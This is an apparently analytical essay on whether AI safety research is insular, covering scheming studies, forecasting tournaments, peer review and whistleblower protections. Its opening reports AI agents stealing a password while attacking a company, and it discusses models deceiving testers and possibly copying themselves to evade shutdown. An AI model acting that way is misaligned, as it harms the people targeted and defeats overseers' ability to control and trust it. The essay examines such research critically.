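The other disputed topic is scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Researchers usually study it by placing a model in an invented situation and checking whether it deceives or disobeys the people in charge. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this work to the ape-language studies of the 1970s.

In those studies, psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees and other apes and reported that the animals could form simple sentences. Herbert Terrace, who led one of the projects, later reviewed its videotapes and found that his chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly copied signs his teachers had just made. The researchers had not lied, but they were fond of the animals, hoped for a discovery and remembered the impressive moments better than the dull ones.

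Summerfield and colleagues see the same conditions in AI safety. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they write that a small set of overlapping authors from a "tight-knit community" produced most of the claims about scheming, and that people who are already worried may read too much into what a model does. If they are right, ten papers by overlapping teams that misread their results in the same way provide little more evidence than one. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

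An invented situation can still reveal something important, just as crash tests are useful even though drivers rarely aim at walls. A test that makes a model deceive its users shows that it can, which is worth knowing before a company gives it access to anything valuable. But calling the result scheming adds a claim about the model's goals. To support that claim, researchers need comparisons in which the same behavior would have an innocent explanation, such as confusion or following the story in the instructions.

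Claims about AI are also easier to check than claims about apes were. Few people could visit Nim, but many laboratories can give the same test to the same model, at least when its maker allows access. Skeptics can also review published transcripts, as Terrace reviewed his tapes, and this can take only an afternoon.

In the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. Skeptics can no longer say that AI systems misbehave only in situations that worried researchers wrote for them, which makes it much harder to dismiss the fear of disobedient AI as groupthink. But the break-ins don't show that the agents had hidden goals, since a system may steal a password simply because that looks like the quickest way to finish its task. The warning from the ape studies still applies to claims about what goes on inside such systems.

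### What 17 insiders said

People in AI safety are quite willing to criticize the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 experts about the future of AI and what to do about it. Asked about the community's mistakes, nine said it relied too much on abstract theory and eight said it was too insular. These are minimum figures, because the interviews were loosely structured and others may have thought insularity was a problem without mentioning it.

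They meant several things by it. Some thought that safety researchers had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, although the technical problems are often the same. For example, keeping a chatbot from producing abuse is a good test of whether anyone can make it follow human values at all. Others wanted more contact with universities and social scientists, or less jargon. Four of the 17 worried that too many people adopted the opinions of a few leaders. One suspected that some rationalists had kept outsiders away on purpose. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that an outsider can't easily tell sincere safety work from an attempt to gain power, because, as Transformer quotes him, the two "tend to lead to the same outcomes".

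The interviews are weak evidence of how insular the field is, since the 17 prominent insiders are not a random sample and the question invited complaints. They are better evidence that the field is not an echo chamber. Members of an echo chamber, as Nguyen describes it, learn to explain away outside critics, but about half of these interviewees raised the critics' main charge themselves. However, a community that prides itself on self-criticism can come to treat admitting a fault as enough, without fixing it.

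Some readers of *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* blamed outsiders. One commented that the scientific establishment had ignored AI safety from 2003 to 2023 and that the field's habits were "essentially a trauma response". The same reader had heard that AI ethicists were uncooperative when safety researchers approached them, but wondered whether the safety side was just bad at making allies. The complaint about outsiders has some merit. Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Barker found that new religions commonly face such suspicion, and people who face it for twenty years tend to stop asking for outsiders' opinions.

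### Other reasons for clustering

Insularity can explain why AI safety researchers share funders, co-authors and topics, but so can several less worrying causes. The evidence is good enough to rank these explanations roughly.

Access to models explains a lot about where people work. In 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialized chips, and the companies that own the best models don't let outsiders examine them freely. Researchers who want to study one have to join a company or know someone there. Yet some laboratory employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Access also doesn't explain the choice of topics well, because anyone can practice interpretability on smaller models that are free to download.

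Industry money can make research insular even where effective altruism is not involved. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined AI research in general, including papers from ten leading conferences, and found greater insularity in work funded by large technology companies. Most of those papers presumably have nothing to do with extinction. Some of what critics attribute to the beliefs of AI safety researchers may therefore happen in any field funded by a few rich companies. An interviewee in Bo and colleagues' study worried that people trust the laboratories' findings too readily because they assume the best scientists work there.

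The small number of qualified people probably explains most of the friendships. AI safety had about 400 full-time staff in 2022, so someone who knew 150 of them would have known more than a third of the field and found it hard to hire, review or fund a stranger. Choosing people one already knows also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "literally a random person from the internet".

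The last possible explanation is that the popular topics are promising. Biologists crowded into gene editing once it worked, without being considered insular. This explanation is hard to test while a topic is new, but it predicts that researchers with other funders and friends should find the same topics attractive, and that everyone should leave when the results disappoint. The first prediction holds fairly well for interpretability, which has spread to university departments and some ethics researchers. DeepMind's retreat is early evidence for the second.

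I think the clustering comes mainly from the field's small size and the laboratories' control of the models, and less from shared beliefs among donors. I would be wrong if the clustering continued after the field had grown. Someone who knows 150 people in the field now knows only about 15% of its 1,000 members, so friendship should matter less in hiring every year. By late 2025, applications to MATS, the best-known training program for new safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and getting in was almost as hard as getting into Harvard. A program with that many applicants doesn't need to choose friends of friends, although it can still choose people who already agree with its mentors.

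## Structured debate with outsiders: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Agreement among AI safety researchers would count for more if it held up in debate with people the field had not selected. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, organized such a debate, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters, who had proven records on short-range questions, and 89 experts, including AI researchers and people who study existential risk at think tanks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the forecasters' judgment to produce good predictions that both groups could accept, but the two groups' views did not converge.

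### Four months of paid persuasion

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the results to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the participants debated again and revised their individual forecasts.

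The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so they offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. This gave participants a financial reason to both convince the other side and understand it.

The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, respectively. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

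Such small probabilities are less precise than they look. In the Institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about one in 15 million when they answered in odds. An Institute employee expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about such numbers. But even a much weaker effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups.

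The format probably discouraged persuasion too. Participants recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates they knew only as usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also not independent of the communities that worry about AI, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

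In a post quoted in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), one participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype. He was "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed with them, he wrote. This was a bubble in Nguyen's sense, because he had simply stopped meeting skeptics.

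Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they did not risk being embarrassed by a result soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. Groupthink could explain both findings, but each has another possible explanation. They were worried about AI systems that did not yet exist, so their worry would mostly affect long-range forecasts even if it were correct. People with unusual opinions who assume others think roughly as they do will also misjudge the average opinion, whether or not they belong to a closed group.

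### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside many other questions was not enough. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who aren't worried don't bother to learn them. Asking skeptics to study the arguments is one way to test these explanations.

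The Institute did this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists recommended or approved by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended sessions where they could question experts on AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

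Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, not to anything a skeptic had told them.

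By the end, each side could summarize the other's case well, which is fairly good evidence that ignorance of the arguments did not cause the disagreement. It is weaker evidence about people who have not made up their minds. Anyone the experts persuaded in 2022 would not have qualified as a skeptic in 2023, so the study's skeptics had already heard one round of arguments and rejected them.

Such stubbornness is common in other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change in belief, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars also had new studies to argue over, but no study can yet test a forecast about 2100.

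### The questions that would change their minds

The project's main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. Organizers and participants came up with about 250 and chose the most promising. Participants then estimated how likely the answer to each was to be "yes" and how high they would consider the risk if it was. The table gives each group's median answers for six questions whose answers should be known by 2030.

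| Question | Worried: chance of yes | Worried: risk if yes | Skeptics: chance of yes | Skeptics: risk if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators such as METR find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
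| Experts chosen by the worried group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

No single question was likely to resolve much of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to the first one, among the best they found, would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might later hold, weighted by likelihood. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a one in ten chance of ever moving to 1%, because a higher chance would put their current estimate above 0.1%.

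Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The worried group's estimate would drop to 6% if alignment researchers became much less worried, while the median skeptic's would not change. The worried participants would respond somewhat more to a change of mind among superforecasters. This counts a little against calling them an echo chamber, because they gave outsiders some credence. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants expected their peers to change their minds only for good reasons, so relying on peers need not be blind deference. But if everyone on one side waits for the others, the whole side can keep its view after seeing evidence that would have persuaded each of them alone.

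AI has since solved novel mathematical problems, which both groups had thought unlikely by 2030. By their own estimates, this should hardly have changed their views on the risk. The first question is still open. The Hugging Face break-in resembles part of the scenario it describes, but a "yes" also requires evaluators to conclude that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown.

### What the disagreement turned on

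The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar odds of a very bad outcome within a thousand years, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

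The two groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would change the world. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and that even very capable AI would need a long time to gain physical power. The worried group started from the fact that less intelligent species have often gone extinct after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived.

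The skeptics also thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places. This explains only part of the gap, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

The groups also disagreed about evidence. Worried participants were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while skeptics wanted demonstrations. One skeptic complained that the other side "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Yet several skeptics found their own estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

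### How the short-range forecasts scored

By mid-2025 the Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to four results that AI systems went on to achieve, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
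|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters expected the first Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' Olympiad forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

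Rapid progress in language models lay behind all four results. Counted as a single test, they favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about three to one. Multiplying the ratios in the four rows gives about 65 to one, but that would be right only if the results were independent. The results are useful evidence about how fast AI improves, but much weaker evidence about whether it will kill anyone.

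The experts also overestimated progress in green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected slower change in both fields, which made them less accurate than the experts about AI but more accurate about hydrogen, so their caution was not simply a prejudice against AI.

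Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. But the questions were a poor test of those views. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly or rare events that did not happen. Answers to such questions can't show who is good at foreseeing a sudden change.

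### Telling the explanations apart

The failure to converge could come from groupthink among the worried, undue caution among the skeptics, or honest differences in their starting assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains why starting assumptions matter by citing the mathematician Robert Aumann's proof that fully rational people cannot disagree if they start with identical assumptions, know each other's conclusions, and trust each other's reasoning. People who start from different assumptions can disagree indefinitely without either side being irrational.

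Some evidence suggests that the skeptics and the worried group differ in general outlook. Tournament participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that the skeptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering email, and that some early readers guessed the worried group was more open to new experiences. Personality could therefore affect both which group people join and what they believe.

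The gap between the two groups can grow even when both respond correctly to the same evidence, so a shrinking gap would not be the right test. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. The skeptics should raise their estimate from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the worried group should raise theirs from 20% to about 71%. The gap would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

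The better test is whether people change their forecasts as they said they would. If evaluators report by 2030 that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, the skeptics should raise their risk estimate to about 1%. Staying at 0.1% without a good new reason would suggest undue caution. If no such report appears despite years of careful testing, the worried group should lower its estimate, and failing to do so would suggest groupthink. If both groups update as they said and still disagree, honest differences become the more likely explanation.

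It is unclear how far the worried group's risk estimates should fall after a "no", because their own answers varied. Their median estimate of the risk in that case was 12% when they had ten minutes to think, and 23% when they had about an hour and the question was worded slightly differently. A modest fall would therefore be hard to interpret.

Even a clear result in 2030 would not show how people came to hold their beliefs. Researchers could investigate that by recruiting people with no opinion about AI and randomly assigning them to study the same arguments alone, among worried people, or among skeptics. Groupthink would be the likely cause if people who studied among the worried gave much higher estimates of risk than those who studied alone, or if people who studied among skeptics gave much lower ones. If people who studied alone disagreed as widely as the worried and the skeptics do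 now, the influence of other people could not be the main explanation.

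## Peer review, open criticism and protection for dissenters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made people defend their forecasts to opponents for a few months. Researchers need such criticism all the time to find their own mistakes. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, the philosopher Helen Longino (1996) sets out four conditions a community must meet before its agreement can count as knowledge.

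Longino argues that data alone don't settle a question, because people rely on background assumptions to decide what a result is evidence for. The same result can therefore support different theories. When an AI system deceives a tester, one researcher may see a hidden goal and another may see role-play. Both may overlook the assumptions behind their readings, but a critic who doesn't share those assumptions can point them out.

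Longino therefore requires recognized venues where people can criticize evidence, methods and reasoning. She also requires uptake, meaning that the community changes its beliefs over time in response to criticism rather than merely tolerating it. The community needs public standards that anyone, including outsiders, can use to determine which objections are relevant. Finally, it needs equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from argument and not from money or power. Longino adds that people's authority on a subject can still depend on their training and record.

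These conditions can conflict. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than researchers in other disciplines did. If a field's standards allow only technical tests, a psychologist's objection can seem irrelevant before anyone has answered it. The equality condition raises another problem. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks objects that Longino's account seems to require science to cultivate racists for the sake of diversity. The usual reply is that racists don't take criticism into account, but Hicks thinks their moral views are reason enough to marginalize them. This is a practical problem for LessWrong, which according to Transformer also hosts posts on techno-eugenics, because a forum open to every view may drive away critics it needs more.

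### When sharing results makes a group less reliable

The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that sharing everything with everyone as soon as possible can backfire for researchers.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, can use an old treatment they understand well or a new one that may be better or worse. They learn about the new treatment only by trying it. At the start, they put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% respectively. Each uses the treatment that looks better to them, so only C and D try the new one.

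Suppose the new treatment is better, but each experiment has a 40% chance of suggesting otherwise. There is a 16% chance that C and D both get misleading results. If that happens and all four researchers hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If D had known only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to 56%, and she would have run another experiment.

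If the example continues for a second round with the same odds, a group that shares everything has about a 25% chance of having abandoned the better treatment by then. If C and D see only their own results, C gives up after a bad first result, but D gives up only after two in a row, so the chance that both have stopped is about 6%. However, isolation can also delay the spread of the better treatment. There is a 36% chance that the first two results are both favorable, in which case all four members of the connected group switch to it immediately, while A and B in the separated group go on using the worse one until somebody tells them.

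Zollman's computer simulations produced the same trade-off. Groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbors settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they took much longer. Research on stomach ulcers may be a real example of scientists settling on the wrong answer too soon. A large study in the 1950s found no bacteria in the stomach, and the theory that bacteria cause ulcers fell out of favor until the 1980s, when it turned out to be right. Historians disagree about how much that study contributed to the theory's decline.

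*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the advantage of sparse networks is fragile. In Zollman's simulations, the better method worked 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, a difference that is very hard to detect. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the sparse network's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Large groups gained little from sparse networks even on the hardest problem. With 100 researchers, a fully connected group found the better method 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while a sparse group always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

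Isolation therefore helps mainly when a problem is hard, the group is small and each batch of data is small. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies, such as having some researchers keep testing the less popular option, or agreeing on how much data the group needs before it drops an option. They also cite work showing that well-connected groups do better when some members are trying to sway the rest, which is a real possibility in a field where companies study their own products.

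Zollman (2025) accepts in a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, that diversity of approach matters only for difficult problems. Several experiments with human subjects support that narrower claim, since groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better with less information about one another. Zollman also warns that some ways of preserving diversity can polarize a community. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that a field can do harm by taking too long to agree on a theory that works.

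AI safety has hard questions and little data, so under the model, researchers in the field have some reason to work in separate groups. This complicates the case against insularity only a little, because groups in the model do best when they work apart for a while and then compare results. Critics of AI safety describe a field whose members are closely connected to one another and poorly connected to everyone else. Such a field can agree too early, with few outsiders still testing the option it dropped. The teams at Leverage and the researchers on MIRI's secret projects did work apart, but they seldom compared results, so their separation caused delay without helping to correct errors.

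Sharing conclusions without the data behind them is even riskier. In an example from Zollman's review, people each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. If the first three say red, a fourth person who draws two blue and one red should say red too, and so should everyone after that, even if most of them draw more blue than red. The group can then settle on the wrong color. Groups in laboratory experiments make this mistake, and they sometimes do better when someone ignores the others and announces the color their own draw suggests. A simple remedy is to have people record an estimate before they hear anyone else's, as the tournament did. This works less well among people who already know what their colleagues think.

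### Forum posts, preprints and conferences

A post on LessWrong can attract detailed criticism within hours, and anyone can read the exchange, so such forums satisfy Longino's demand for a venue for criticism very well. They do worse on standards, because nobody has to review a post. A famous author's argument may get a hundred comments while a newcomer's gets none, and readers can't tell whether silence means experts agreed or never looked.

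The Alignment Forum restricts membership to maintain quality. According to its site, newcomers can earn members' trust by producing "lots of great AI alignment content" and posting it on LessWrong. This fits Longino's allowance for competence and keeps the discussion readable. But existing members decide what counts as great, and a statistician who thinks the field's whole approach is mistaken is unlikely to write many posts that would earn admission.

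David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they don't submit their work to the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, he reported three answers in 2023: they didn't know how to write such papers, they were too busy and nobody wanted to, and "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Training could solve the first problem. The last answer is more worrying because it comes close to a definition of an epistemic bubble.

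In *Publish or perish*, Krueger also suggested, cynically by his own account, that staying out of academic venues protects researchers from more skilled competitors who might make their work obsolete. One reader replied that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, while many journals charge for access. Another, who writes for both forum and academic readers, said researchers can easily believe they are making progress when peer reviewers would quickly show that their work is a duplicate or badly thought out. The two replies can both be right, since a post that is free to read may still go uncorrected if people who know the older literature never read it.

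There is a strong case for publishing quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. That argument is partly circular, because the two-year forecast is itself one of the claims that most needs outside review.

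Formal review is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 papers to two committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and the other committee would have rejected more than half of the papers that one accepted. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML, another large conference, publicly condemned the practice. A commenter on Krueger's post who reads neuroscience papers closely said that authors sometimes remark that only their collaborators and referees have read their work as carefully.

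Conferences, unlike most forums, assign reviewers whom the author didn't choose and who may not know the author's reputation. Researchers can get much of the speed of a forum and the independence of conference review by posting a preprint immediately and submitting it for review afterwards, though this takes some weeks of rewriting. The review can then correct an error only after it has started to spread.

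### Paying people to review

*An Alignment Journal* describes plans for a new journal that would combine the speed of a forum with the rigor of formal review. It would pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper, and reward them for being thorough and quick. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer who submitted a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600. Each accepted paper would also carry a "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Outsiders rarely see such comments, because most venues disclose only whether a paper was accepted or rejected.

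The organizers expect to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers. They estimate that the research behind a typical US paper costs $50,000 to $200,000, so this would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost. They tried a cheaper version, at about $850 a paper, on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. The first reviews arrived promptly, but later replies were slow, and authors and reviewers argued surprisingly little over the abstracts. The trial is weak evidence that payment works, because the conference had deadlines of its own and the organizers had not paid or surveyed the reviewers when they described it.

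The plan does well on Longino's conditions if the editors recruit reviewers from neighboring fields. But authors who can't accept the wording of a reviewer abstract may withdraw the paper, in which case the journal publishes nothing. Editors will therefore feel pressure to soften the harshest abstracts, which are the ones readers most need. The organizers worry that editors might favor friends when setting payments, and that other academics will see the scheme as another way to pocket donors' money.

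The Unjournal commissions public evaluations of research that has already appeared elsewhere. Authors can ignore an evaluation, but they can't block it by withdrawing the paper. In April, the Unjournal's team was weighing a faster, lighter track for work on AI governance (*Team Discussion*, 2026).

### The proposal for stricter norms

In July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed a code of eight principles for the whole field. Under the code, researchers should release their data and methods, report failures and conflicts of interest, and claim no more than their evidence supports. They should also have outsiders verify major results, keep their materials usable, invite deliberate attempts to break their findings, and keep a list of what they don't know. The eighth principle is less settled, since the main statement describes it as habits that separate speculation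 from fact, while the scoring guide describes it as clear advice on what decisions a claim can support.

The requirements increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would need to do little more than label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts, while a company that uses a study to justify releasing a model would have to follow all eight principles. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but a committee with an outside member would have to approve the restriction, sign a public record of it and set a date or condition for reviewing it. MIRI's 2018 secrecy policy, by contrast, left such decisions to insiders.

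Evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the field needs such a code. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited independent verification of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations. One person scored all ten, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. A separate audit scored eight influential papers from zero to two on each principle. According to its text, independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but in its results table three of the four groups scored between 0.75 and 1. An outside reviewer could have caught that inconsistency.

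Nobody has yet shown that following the code makes research more accurate, and the paper describes the code as an untested proposal. The plan for testing it includes a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts the rules for some projects and compares those projects with others.

A laboratory that adopted the code alone would be at a disadvantage because its rivals could move faster. The paper therefore proposes that conferences, funders or regulators impose the rules on everyone. It also suggests that funders spend 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets on trying to refute prominent claims. If Coefficient Giving applied that to the roughly $110 million a year it has been giving to groups working on advanced AI, it would spend $5.5 to $11 million a year.

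Researchers could also comply with the code by producing convincing documents and changing nothing else. To prevent this, the paper proposes choosing some claims at random for hostile checking. If checkers examined 10% of claims, a laboratory with 20 unsound claims would have an 88% chance of having at least one of them examined. The method fails if the checkers depend on the same donor as the people they check, or hope to work for those people.

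### Legal protection for people who speak up

Some criticism never reaches a reviewer because the person who could make it would lose their job. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that train the largest AI models if they report that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's safety rules. The company may not punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

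California already protected employees who report violations of the law. SB 53 also covers reports of danger, because building a dangerous system may be legal. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This high standard helps employees who can't see the company's internal messages.

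But the protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who makes models more capable may fall outside it. To be protected, employees must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. METR is a private nonprofit, so the law would probably not protect the conduct that Tomek Korbak says OpenAI objected to before it fired him in 2026. The law also doesn't cover telling a journalist or posting on a forum. It gives employees a private channel but doesn't ensure what Longino calls uptake, because officials may lack the expertise to judge a report and colleagues in the field may never hear of it.

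The European Union's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the EU AI Act from August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current employees, and it allows people to go public if the authorities fail to act in time. But it applies to breaches of the law, so someone who reports a danger that the AI Act doesn't forbid may not be protected.

Evidence from other industries suggests that protection alone has limited effect. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been forced out or had seen their duties change significantly. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared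 with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. SB 53 offers no reward, and a researcher who speaks out about an AI company may give up millions of dollars in shares. Rewards would also give people a reason to exaggerate, and they would be harder to calculate for a disaster that didn't happen than for a fraudulent bill.

Nobody yet knows how well SB 53 works. Starting in 2027, the attorney general is due to publish anonymized information about employees' reports. Few reports could mean either that the companies are safe or that their employees are afraid to report problems.

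### Complaints and silence agreements

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month and its directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. At Leverage, by contrast, Emily Crotteau's warning about bodywork went to the founder who wanted the work to continue. At Black Lotus, Brent Dill chose who would answer complaints about him.

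A small group could copy the principle by appointing in advance an outsider to hear complaints, whom the leader can't dismiss. This takes little more than the outsider's time. Most of the evidence for it comes from cases where nobody did it. Some people who had bad experiences at Leverage refused to talk to its own inquiry, and Jessica Taylor took years to describe hers at MIRI. An outside channel can also fail if the outsider is a friend of the leader or can only listen. Strict confidentiality protects the person who complains, but it also prevents others from noticing when several people have complained about the same person.

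Limiting silence agreements takes even fewer resources. SB 53 forbids contracts that would block the reports it protects, and a federal rule bars anyone from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither protects a former employee's public criticism of a company's research. Some companies have voluntarily gone further. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised that no non-disparagement clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. But a company can revise such a policy, and even a void clause can keep people quiet, as Leverage's exit agreement may have done. Companies could reduce that risk by telling every former employee in writing exactly what they may discuss. They would still need to protect trade secrets and details that could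 help an attacker, and people will disagree about which details those are.

### Keeping funding, housing, therapy and supervision apart

Legal rights are of limited use to people who would lose their home by exercising them, which is one reason for Brennan's advice to keep work, housing and therapy separate. Suppose someone has a job, a home and a therapist, and a 10% chance of losing each in a given year. If one organization provides all three, there is a 10% chance of losing everything at once. If three unconnected people provide them, that chance falls to 0.1%, though the chance of losing at least one rises to 27%. People can disagree more safely when they are unlikely to lose all three.

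Established professions have similar rules. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists must avoid a second relationship with a client, such as employing the client, if it could impair their judgment or lead to exploitation. The code doesn't bind the unlicensed coaches and "debuggers" who do much of this work around AI groups. An organization can still adopt a similar rule by forbidding managers to run psychological sessions with their staff, and by giving staff who live in its housing a lease that outlasts the job. No trial has tested such rules in groups like these, and the best evidence for them is former members' reports about trainers at Leverage.

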